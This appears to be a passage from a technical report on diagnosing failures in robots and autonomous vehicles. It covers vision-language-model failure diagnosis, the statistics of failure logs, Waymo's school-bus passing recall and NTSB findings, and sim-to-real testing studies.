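In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) create failures deliberately so that they know the cause of each one. They take a successful simulated run, go back to the start of one subtask, change one thing, such as the height at which the gripper closes, and run the subtask again. They keep a failure only if the recording shows what went wrong.

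On these failures, GPT-5.5 named the cause correctly in 39.8% of navigation cases and 43.2% of manipulation cases. Smaller models built for robotics scored below 20% on most of these tests. Pan and colleagues found that such models often described a failed run plausibly without identifying the condition blocking progress. Training on failures of the same kind raised the accuracy of one of the smaller models to 58.2% on navigation and 54.6% on manipulation.

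Language models can score much higher on an easier test. In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 80 failed runs of tabletop tasks, had people label the stage and cause of each failure, and gave the recordings to GPT-5.5. The model got both labels right for 69 runs (86%) on its first attempt and for five more on its second. Of the remaining six, four involved small camera shifts and two a change in lighting.

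| Test | Source of the right answer | Correct or in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, simulated | experts | 0.76 |
| RoboFail, real | experts | 0.567 |
| Yu and colleagues' own runs | human labels | 86% |
| ViFailback, best model | human labels | 65% |
| Pan and colleagues, navigation | known change | 40% |
| Pan and colleagues, manipulation | known change | 43% |

These scores are not directly comparable. Yu and colleagues told their model that every run had failed, gave it views from two cameras and had it choose answers from lists adapted to the tasks. ViFailback, a public dataset on which the same group tested several models, offers only four possible causes, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Pan and colleagues' model had to state which object was involved, what was wrong with it and what happened as a result. Diagnosing failures from a deployment log is probably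 most like this last test, because nobody can be sure of having listed the right causes beforehand.

Random errors in the language model's explanations matter less than systematic ones. If 30 of 50 explanations attribute the failure to glass doors, a few mistakes won't hide the pattern from a developer. But if the model regularly mistakes glass doors for poor lighting, it will produce a large, coherent failure mode called "poor lighting", and adding more recordings will make that mode look more convincing. Merging several groupings doesn't help, because they all start from the same explanations.

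### Looking for the first thing that went wrong

A common error is to mistake a consequence for the cause. If a gripper closes badly on a cup, the cup may slip later and land beside the shelf. A model may then classify the run as "dropped object" or "missed the shelf", because the fall is the most conspicuous event in the recording. In one ViFailback case, the model attributed the failure to the way a marker landed on a rim, but the human label placed it 67 frames earlier, in the planning of the first subtask.

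Yu and colleagues designed F4R to look for the earliest visible anomaly in a recording. It picks out stretches with a lot of movement and arranges frames from each into a sheet, with the two camera views side by side. A vision-language model examines the sheets in order, then returns to the first one that shows signs of failure and identifies the frame where the trouble starts.

The program then checks the diagnosis by rebuilding the scene in a simulator and running the original policy there. If the policy succeeds more than 70% of the time, the rebuilt scene hasn't reproduced the weakness, so the program rejects the diagnosis and tries again. After three rejections, it stops diagnosing and trains the policy on broadly varied scenes instead. This check can catch a badly wrong diagnosis, but if the rebuilt scene has the right objects in the right places, the policy may fail there even when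 the diagnosis is wrong about which feature caused the failure. Changing only the suspected feature, as Fremont and colleagues did with the shadow in the TaxiNet tests, would be a stricter test.

On a real arm, F4R raised the average success rate across four tasks from 26% to 90% in the conditions where failures had occurred. Training on broadly varied simulated scenes without the diagnosis reached 77.5%. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the diagnosis added ten successes. That difference is probably not just luck, but most of the improvement came from training in the rebuilt simulation.

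F4R judges a failed run without comparing it to a successful one. Ding, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Zetta ζ*, make that comparison. Their system divides each task into milestones, such as grasping a bottle and lifting it, and records the states that successful simulated runs pass through at each one. In a failed run, it finds the earliest time t at which

dist(sₜ, sₜʳᵉᶠ) > ε

Here sₜ is the state of the failed run, sₜʳᵉᶠ is a state from successful runs at the same milestone, and ε is the permitted difference. The system groups failures by what was happening at that moment, including the position of the gripper relative to the object and the first milestone the run missed. It then diagnoses the most typical failure in each group and, without changing the learned policy, writes one small program to detect the problem and another to recover from it.

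The system tests its explanations by trying out the repairs. At first, the robot succeeded in placing a wine bottle in a bowl in only 10% of runs. The gripper's poor approach seemed an adequate explanation, but improving it raised success only to 15%. The next repair made the robot check that the gripper still held the bottle before carrying it, and success rose to 95%.

Ding and colleagues test a repair on unseen starting conditions only after it fixes every failure in its group. Average success rose from 32% to 71% across 40 combinations of task and test condition. (The 90.8% in the paper's summary covers only the 20 combinations from the easier set of tasks.) On another benchmark with 18 kitchen tasks, average success rose from 74% to 94%. These results are for the whole system and don't show how often the diagnoses were right.

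Comparing failures with successes requires some successes, and in 19 of the 40 combinations the original policy failed all 20 test runs. The method may also count an unusual but harmless movement as the first departure. All the tests took place in simulation, where the program can look up the exact position of every object, but a deployment log may contain only camera images.

### What a log of failures leaves out

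Even with a correct explanation for every recording, a log that contains only failures, unlike TaxiNet's error table, cannot show which conditions are dangerous. Suppose 40 of a car's 100 failures happened at night. Day looks worse, with 60 failures. But if only 10% of the driving took place at night, the ratio of the two failure rates is

(40 / 0.10) ÷ (60 / 0.90) = 400 ÷ 66.7 = 6

The car fails six times as often per trip at night. In 100,000 trips, it would have 40 failures in 10,000 night trips (0.4%) and 60 in 90,000 day trips (0.07%). If 40% of the trips had been at night, the same 100 failures would mean equal rates. If 60% had been at night, they would mean a night rate less than half the day rate.

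The share of failures helps a developer decide what to repair first, because fixing every night failure would remove 40 of the 100. The developer needs the failure rate to decide whether the car should drive at night, or to predict what will happen when its use changes.

A language model might also name a failure mode after a supposed cause, such as sunlight on the floor, that is just as common on the robot's successful trips.

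A developer doesn't need to analyse every successful run to correct for this. When failures are rare, a random sample of successes is enough. Medical researchers use the same approach, called a case-control study, to look for the causes of rare diseases. Say that 10 of 100 randomly chosen successful trips were at night. The odds ratio is

(40 × 90) / (60 × 10) = 6

which is close to the true ratio of the failure rates as long as few trips fail. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 13, and a larger sample of successes would narrow it.

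The successful trips have to be a random sample, however. Moura and colleagues' 750 clips of normal driving are labeled for light and weather, but they aren't a random sample, because the cameras saved a clip only after hard braking or sudden acceleration. If people brake hard more often at night, these clips will over-represent night driving, and the comparison will make night driving look safer than it is.

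## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, the hinged stop sign on the bus's side. Waymo changed its software and filed a recall, but more incidents followed. Most public information about the incidents comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes.

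### Other people's cameras

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta and approached the side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. A local television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a bus that month, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

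NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, citing media reports. It had only this one incident on file. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and after talking to the company, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

Many of the incidents were in Austin, Texas, where cameras on the school buses film cars that pass the stop arm. On 20 November the school district, Austin ISD, wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car drove on past the bus.

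Waymo's own monitoring also detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September and then drove on. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but the descriptions differ, so this may have been another car. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in such events and found a cause. The documents do not show whether they found it before or after NHTSA opened its evaluation.

Outsiders have an advantage in finding this kind of failure because a bus camera does not depend on the car's sensors or software. A car that passes a bus without touching anything sets off no collision alarm, and if its software calculated that it should move, the log may contain nothing marked as an error. However, the camera records only the cars that break the law, and a district without cameras will have few records of any kind. Waymo's Atlanta service area includes part of DeKalb County, whose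 school district said it had received no similar reports (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025), possibly because the cars behaved better there or because nobody filmed them.

### A feature for getting out of the way

Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form that a manufacturer files for a recall. Its cars have features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. In the faulty encounters, these features worked against the rule about stop arms:

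1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While it waited, the software determined that the car might be in the way of the school bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. To get out of the way, the car set off again.
4. It passed the bus before the driver had switched off the lights or folded the stop arm.

The features predated the problem, which according to Waymo appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025. That release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. It changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the new predictions led the cars to determine that they were blocking school buses. A feature that had apparently been harmless around school buses became dangerous because its input had changed. Testing the new predictor alone might not have revealed this, since a predictor can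 become more accurate on average and still trigger an old rule at the wrong moment.

The public record does not show which learned component, if any, was at fault. Neural networks often predict the movements of other road users, but Waymo did not state in its filing whether its predictor was learned, and the field for describing the cause is blank. The predictor may have wrongly forecast that the bus was about to pull out. Or the forecast may have been reasonable, and the fault may have been in a rule that prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the stop arm.

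A developer with the logs could check whether the predictor caused the failure by replacing its output with a forecast that the bus stays stopped, as it actually did. Fremont and colleagues used this method on TaxiNet, replacing the network's estimates with the true values. If the software then keeps the car stationary, the predictor caused the failure.

Waymo could also run the software releases from before and after 20 August on the recorded sensor data. This comparison needs only the recording up to the moment the car set off. The filing mentions a "successful validation" of the repair but doesn't describe the tests.

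### The update and the recall

On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to issue a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. The release also changed the cars' behaviour around stopped school buses in other ways, so even a clear improvement after November would not show which change caused it.

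Five of the 19 Austin violations occurred after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that updates were in place. Some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, because the installation took until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district later told CBS News that Waymo had refused to suspend its service during those hours (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

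Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The company owned all of them and had already updated them, so none had to go to a workshop.

In its filing, Waymo links 12 citations to the defect, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had counted 20 citations by 1 December, so at least eight are missing from Waymo's list. They may have had another cause, or Waymo may not have traced their cause yet. The last listed citation came three days before the update was complete, which is consistent with a successful repair. But Waymo doesn't explain in the filing how it chose the citations, and the argument would be circular if Waymo had left out later ones because the update was already in place.

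The incidents in Atlanta also hint at a second cause. The school district there had reported six since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, the defect described in the filing cannot explain it. The manoeuvres also varied between videos. In at least three, the car crossed a double yellow line to go around the bus, and in the others it slowed or briefly stopped, then continued on its path.

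### Did the update help?

The Austin count continued to rise. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* put it at at least 22 after an incident on 19 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put it at 24 by mid-January. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23 at about the same time. Atlanta's count had reached nine by the end of January.

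The violation counts for the eight weeks from 19 November are compatible with a large improvement and with almost none. Waymo's cars committed five more violations in that period, while the earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced 12. But American schools close for Thanksgiving and Christmas. If Austin's were closed for three of the eight weeks, the earlier rate would have produced only 7.5 violations on average, and chance alone would result in five or fewer about a quarter of the time. The number of Waymo cars in the city may also have changed.

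In a video from 19 December, a car appeared to slow without fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. From outside, this looks much like the event of 22 September, which Waymo identified as the first known case of the defect. The priority-vehicle feature might still have been active in some situations, or the software might have failed to register the stop arm, and bus camera footage cannot show which happened.

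### The question sent to Michigan

The best-documented incident after the update had an at least partly different cause. The NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January 2026 and published its preliminary findings in March as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two through lanes in each direction. It was daylight and clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

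The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, a service whose workers give driverless cars information or advice from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

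The car's first action was correct, and so was asking for help if its software was unsure. The failure came from the combination of car and worker. In the formula for a trajectory's probability, the worker's answer adds an uncertain step between the car's state and its next action. A simulator that always supplied the right answer would never produce this failure, however many runs the developers simulated. To reproduce it, they would need to model how often workers make mistakes and which scenes and question wordings lead to them.

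The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered "No" or determined a probable cause. The worker may have had a poor view of the bus, or looked at an image taken between two flashes of the lights. The question also combined two things, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active. Even if the worker made a mistake, the system's design allowed one "No" to send the car past two extended stop arms. Better training for the workers would address the mistake. Programming the car to stay stopped for an extended stop arm would prevent the violation even when the worker is wrong, provided the car's own sensors detect the arm.

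NHTSA had already asked about this possibility in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December. It began by asking what role remote assistance plays and what criteria the software or a remote worker may use to decide that a car can pass a stopped school bus.

### One failure with several causes

Several mechanisms can cause a car to pass a stopped school bus, and each would leave different traces in the car's log.

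| Possible cause | What the log might contain | A repair that might help |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses the stop arm or the lights | No active signals among the detected objects | New training images, a better camera |
| The software determines that the car is blocking the bus | Signals detected, then a decision to clear the way | Give the stop arm priority |
| The software treats the bus as a parked obstacle | A planned path around the bus | A separate rule for school buses |
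| A remote worker gives a wrong answer | A question and a reply | A better view for the worker, a second check |

Waymo's filing describes the second cause, and the NTSB's report describes the fourth. The other two are possible, but no public document confirms them. For example, the car that crossed a double yellow line in Atlanta would fit the third cause, but it would also fit the second if the software had determined that the bus needed room.

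This makes it hard to judge a repair by counting incidents. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 20 stopped buses in a term, 12 because of the priority-vehicle feature and eight for other reasons. An update that completely removes the first cause leaves eight violations. The school district would correctly conclude that the cars still break the law, and the company would correctly conclude that its repair worked. If the update instead halved the violations from every cause, ten would remain. It would be hard to tell from totals of eight and ten whether an update had removed the original defect or only reduced it.

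The developers therefore have to assign a cause to each incident, both before and after the repair. If incidents from the cause they tried to repair stop but others continue at the same rate, they have to look for more repairs. If incidents from that cause continue, the first repair was inadequate.

A repair may also make another cause of failure more common. A car that no longer hurries out of the way will wait longer beside the bus, and it may send more questions to remote workers while it waits. If the workers get one answer in 200 wrong, a thousand extra questions would add about five wrong answers. Nothing in the public record shows that this happened at Waymo, but the data NHTSA requested, including the time of each call for assistance, could show whether it did.

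### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA uses a recall query to examine whether an earlier recall solved the problem, so opening one is not a finding that the repair failed. In this one, the agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

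The agency's main reason, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, is that "a majority of incidents" it had identified came after the remedy date. This shows that the update did not end the outward failure. It is much weaker evidence of how far the update reduced the failure, because the two periods differ so much in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. For example, 12 incidents in nine weeks followed by 15 in the next 30 school weeks would put the majority after the update, although the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. People were also watching Waymo's cars more closely by then, so they may have noticed a larger share of violations.

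Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post whose author read NHTSA's document, reports that the document lists eight citations from Austin but marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

### Waymo's case

In its defence, Waymo stated in its filing that the defect had caused no collisions. It added that the sensors and software for detecting pedestrians and avoiding collisions kept working while a car wrongly passed a bus, so the car could still brake for a child.

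The lack of collisions is reassuring but doesn't show that the risk is small. By late January the two districts had counted at most 33 passes, with no reported collision. If the passes were independent, the zero-failure bound would put the chance of a collision below about 9% per pass, with 95% confidence, and a risk close to that limit would be unacceptable. Evidence that the true risk is far lower has to come from Waymo's wider record. Waymo claims to have 12 times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers do, and NPR notes that two independent analyses support the general claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. But those crash figures cover all kinds of driving, and children getting off a bus may run into the road because they expect the traffic to have stopped.

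The second argument is that one or two known violations a week would be a small fraction of all school bus encounters. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January that the cars safely handled thousands of these encounters every week, as Blad reports. But the encounters took place across the country, while most of the known violations come from Austin. "Encounters" may also include buses that were moving or had their signals off, which don't show whether a car waits for a stop arm.

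In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), Waymo's Peña said he believed that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses. Austin's schools reported thousands of stop-arm violations in the same school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus as well as Waymo's car. But people also drive most of the cars, so the comparison needs violation rates rather than counts, as with the night-time failures in the last section. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing does not give the figures.

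In early January, Waymo told The Independent that performance had materially improved since the update, and that it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. By November 2026, it also said it had received no citations since March. This is stronger evidence of improvement than the counts from the first winter. If citations had continued at one a week, the probability of even five school weeks in a row without any would have been less than 1%, and Waymo claims a much longer run. If the bus cameras and the police carried on as before, something probably changed around March.

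It is unclear what changed. The change came almost four months after the update that the recall describes, and Waymo revises its software often. The company may have released a better version, given its remote workers new instructions or changed its routes. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that Waymo welcomes discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. A recall is meant to fix one defect with one remedy, but the car that passed a bus in January may have been running a different controller from the one that stopped for a bus in April.

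### The figures that would settle it

The most useful figure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus with its signals on, broken down by software release and city. It could be compared with the same figure for human drivers at the same stops to test the claim that the cars do better than people. NHTSA would also need the cause of each incident and a record of every question to a remote worker in order to judge the repair.

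Waymo should be able to measure most of this. If its cars met 2,000 such buses a week, 15 weeks without a violation would cover 30,000 encounters, enough to put the violation rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Waymo would have to check the encounters with something other than the software that decides whether to stop, because if that software missed a stop arm, it would miss the violation too.

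NHTSA's December 2025 request covers much of the list. The agency asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. For every incident, it also asked for the software version, the time of any call for remote assistance, video and an explanation of the car's decision. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to reply. Neither the recall filing nor the NTSB's preliminary report gives the number of encounters or a violation rate. Even a published reply may omit them, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. In a separate investigation, opened after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, the public copy of Waymo's answers has a blank space after a question about how its cars approach school zones.

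### Keeping the cars off flooded roads

Waymo responded differently to another failure in 2026. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

In both recalls, the car had responded to the hazard but then failed to stay out of it. Waymo traced the school-bus defect to releases from an eleven-week period, but the flood recall covers software going back to March 2022, so undoing a recent change could not fix the flood problem.

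On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, whereas the school-bus recall came 71 days after the first known event. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

The restriction changes the scenario distribution but not the controller. It works without a diagnosis, because a car that stays away from flooded roads cannot drive into the water for any reason. But it depends on knowing where the floods will be, so it might not cover a flood from a burst water main on a dry day.

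The Austin district had asked for the same kind of restriction, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours. The restriction would also have kept the car off East Oltorf Street at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, regardless of whether the software, the worker or the question was at fault.

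## From simulated failures to a test track

Waymo's failures happened on real streets, but a search in simulation leaves open whether its failures would ever happen outside the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked this with a full-sized autonomous car. They simulated encounters between the car and a pedestrian, then repeated a few of them on a test track. (Fremont was also the first author of the TaxiNet study.)

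### A pedestrian who hesitates

The car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ with a laser scanner (lidar), three cameras and a GPS unit accurate to about 2 cm. It ran Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's neural networks detect obstacles in the lidar data, and other components predict how the obstacles will move and plan the car's path. The track was GoMentum Station in Concord, California. The simulator, LGSVL, ran the same software in a digital copy of the track's streets, which the team built from lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs.

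In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. The starting positions were fixed, and three numbers varied:

- the delay before the pedestrian sets off, from 7 to 15 seconds
- the distance the pedestrian walks before stopping, from 4 to 7 m
- the length of the stop, from 1 to 3 seconds

The specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian, so the robustness score was the smallest distance between the two, in metres, minus 2.5. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper but only 0.95 m from its side. A pedestrian at the limit is therefore 0.4 m from the car when in front of it, but about 1.5 m away when beside it.

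The team used Scenic and VerifAI, the tools from the TaxiNet tests, to draw 1,294 cases at random and simulate them. About 2% violated the specification. A plot of the scores showed one main cluster of violations and some others at long delays, which the track equipment could not easily reproduce.

The researchers picked seven cases by eye. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), and two had passed and were surrounded by other passes (S1 and S2). The remaining three, which they called marginal (M1 to M3), had passed but lay close to failures in the plot, so a small timing error on the track might turn them into failures. The researchers could not have identified all three marginal cases from each case's own score, because M3 had a larger simulated clearance than S1.

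### 23 runs on the track

On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so the team started a timer when the car moved off and launched the dummy by hand when the timer ran out. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Track runs | Violations |
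|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 4 | 2 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 4 | 3 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 2 | 0 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 5 | 0 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 3 | 1 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 3 | 0 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 2 | 0 |

The cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), and those that were safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 (93.3%). In one of the violations, the car braked, then crept forward and hit the dummy, which was standing still.

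With so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide: 24% to 91% for the unsafe cases and 68% to 99.8% for the safe ones. If the simulator's classifications were unrelated to the track results, the chance of at least five of the six violations falling among the eight runs of the unsafe cases would be less than 1%. But runs of the same case are not independent. Violations occurred in both unsafe cases and in one of the other five, and three cases picked at random would include both unsafe ones one time in seven. The five runs of S1 and S2 had no violations, which shows only that their violation rate is below 45%.

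The study therefore shows that a failure found in simulation can also happen on a real car, but it doesn't reliably establish how often this happens. The conditions were also favourable, because the team had modelled the simulator's streets on the test track.

### Comparing a real trajectory with a simulated one

Because someone launched the dummy by hand, a track run never matched its simulated case exactly. To remove this difference, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from the recordings of four track runs and simulated each run again, five times. They then measured how far apart the car's real and simulated trajectories were, using the Skorokhod metric:

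D(x, y) = min over r of max { maxₜ |r(t) − t|, maxₜ ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ }

x and y are the two trajectories, and r matches each moment t of one run to a moment r(t) of the other. D is the greater of the largest shift in time and the largest remaining gap in position, under the best possible matching. Two identical drives that start a second apart have a distance of 1, and so do two drives that differ by a metre at a single point. The team also used dynamic time warping, which averages the gap over the whole run, so a difference at one point barely affects the result.

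| Comparison | Skorokhod distance | Average gap (time warping) |
|---|---|---|
| Real run and its simulations | 5.1 to 10.9 | 0.90 to 1.39 |
| Simulations of the same run | 1.1 to 3.7 | 0.17 to 0.37 |

A limit on the Skorokhod distance would let developers transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road. If the real car could be 5 m from its simulated position, a simulated run would need a margin of at least 5 m to guarantee that the real run is safe. None of the seven cases had a margin above 3.5 m.

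Some causes of the differences between the simulated and real runs were visible. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately. Apollo would not start from the real car's starting position, so the researchers moved the simulated car slightly. They also list sparser lidar data in simulation and different computers, which can change the software's timing. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation among the five repeats must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The team did not vary these causes one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

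The researchers also replayed the track recordings in Apollo's viewer to look for the car's mistakes. They attributed the collision to perception, because Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four violations, the planner kept switching between giving way and going first.

F1 failed once because of perception and once because of planning, so repeats of the same case can fail for different reasons. The researchers diagnosed only the track runs, not the simulated ones. A case that fails both in simulation and on the track may have a different cause in each, and a repair for the simulated failure might then not fix the real one.

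### What a track can reveal

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the sim-to-real gap for driving alone. Developers can decide what to test on a track more easily if they separate errors in simulated physics and sensing, errors in the simulated behavior of other people and vehicles, and scenarios missing from the simulator.

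A track test is well suited to finding errors in a simulator's physics and sensing because the car, its sensors and the road are real. The survey *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) lists friction, wear, deformation and imperfect sensor calibration among the things simulators model poorly. It adds that small hardware differences can make two copies of the same robot behave differently, so results from one car may not hold for the whole fleet.

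Developers can test whether simulated physics or simulated sensing causes a mismatch between simulation and reality by replacing only one of them with the real thing. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a real small-scale car around a room while feeding its controller simulated sensor data. In another set-up, they used the car's real sensor data and inserted virtual obstacles. Errors in sensing changed the car's behaviour more than errors in motion did, and only the set-up with real sensor data reproduced the failures seen in fully real tests.

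Errors in how the simulator models other people are harder to find on a track. The dummy walked in a straight line at 1 m/s whatever the car did, just like the simulated pedestrian. A real person might jump back or wave the car through. If the programmed behaviour is unrealistic, the simulator and the track can agree and both be wrong. Recordings from real streets are a better check on how pedestrians behave.

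A track test cannot reveal a missing scenario either, because testers set up only the scenarios they have already thought of. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving scenario in five layers: the road, signs and traffic lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, road users, and weather and light. The GoMentum tests varied only one road user and nothing in the other four layers, so they could not have shown how the car treats a hesitant pedestrian in the rain or beside roadworks.

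### False alarms and missed failures

A gap between simulation and the real world can produce two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the controller fails only in simulation, and developers may spend weeks repairing a fault that doesn't occur in the real world. In a missed failure, the controller passes in simulation but fails in the real world, so developers trust it too much.

A team that tests only its simulated failures on the track can measure false alarms but not missed failures, because a missed failure is a case that passed in simulation but fails on the track. Fremont's team found one missed failure, in M3, because they also tested cases that had passed in simulation.

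Even a low rate of missed failures can matter, because so many simulated cases pass. Of the 1,294 simulated cases, about 26 failed and 1,268 passed. At the rates seen on the track, about 16 of the simulated failures and 85 of the simulated passes would fail in reality. The figure of 85 is only illustrative, because the researchers did not choose the passing cases for the track at random and deliberately included some near failures. A random sample of passes would give a fair estimate.

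A more recent study tested equal numbers of simulated failures and passes on a real robot. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, used a small rover that follows a taped track by camera. They searched for patterns of noisy spots which, when added to the camera image, made the rover leave the track. From 600 patterns they chose 30 that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not, and ran each once on the real rover. Each pattern had run twice in simulation, which gave 120 comparisons:

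| | Rover failed | Rover stayed on track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulation passed | 28 | 31 |

The rover failed 95% of the time when the simulation had failed (the precision), but it also failed in 28 of the 59 comparisons in which the simulation had passed. The simulator therefore predicted 58 of 86 real failures, a recall of 67%. If the team had tested only the simulated failures, the simulator would have looked excellent because they would not have found the other 28.

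That recall applies only to a sample in which half the cases fail in simulation. If 2% failed, as in the pedestrian tests, the same error rates would give a recall of about 4%.

The simulator may not be the only cause of the missed failures. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, whereas the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the rover less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues use this difference in tracks to explain why the real rover failed sooner, but suggest sensor noise, friction and lighting as causes of the missed failures. The tighter turns could explain many of the missed failures too. Running the 30 passing patterns on a simulated copy of the U-shaped track would help separate the two explanations.

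*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers robot programs that AI agents write and test in simulation, notes that researchers rarely measure whether programs that pass in simulation also pass on the robot.

### When simulators disagree

A developer without a test track can run the same case in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives an example with a learned lane-keeping controller on a 70 m road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others.

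They searched for failures in one simulator at a time, then repeated a selection of them in the two others. They counted a failure as confirmed only if the car left its lane in all five repeats in both. On average, 47% of the repeated failures were confirmed. When the search used two simulators and favoured roads on which the car failed in both, 70% were confirmed in the third. Part of this increase arises because these failures had to recur in only one more simulator instead of two.

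The best pair of simulators depended on the controller. One pair had 99% of its failures confirmed for one controller but only 25% for another, so a developer cannot assume that a pair that is reliable for one controller will be reliable for others.

Requiring simulators to agree reduces false alarms but can miss more real failures. If only one simulator models glare correctly, a search that favours agreement will tend to discard real failures caused by glare. Simulators can also share an error, such as camera images that are too clean. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect in the controller, but did not test this on a real car.

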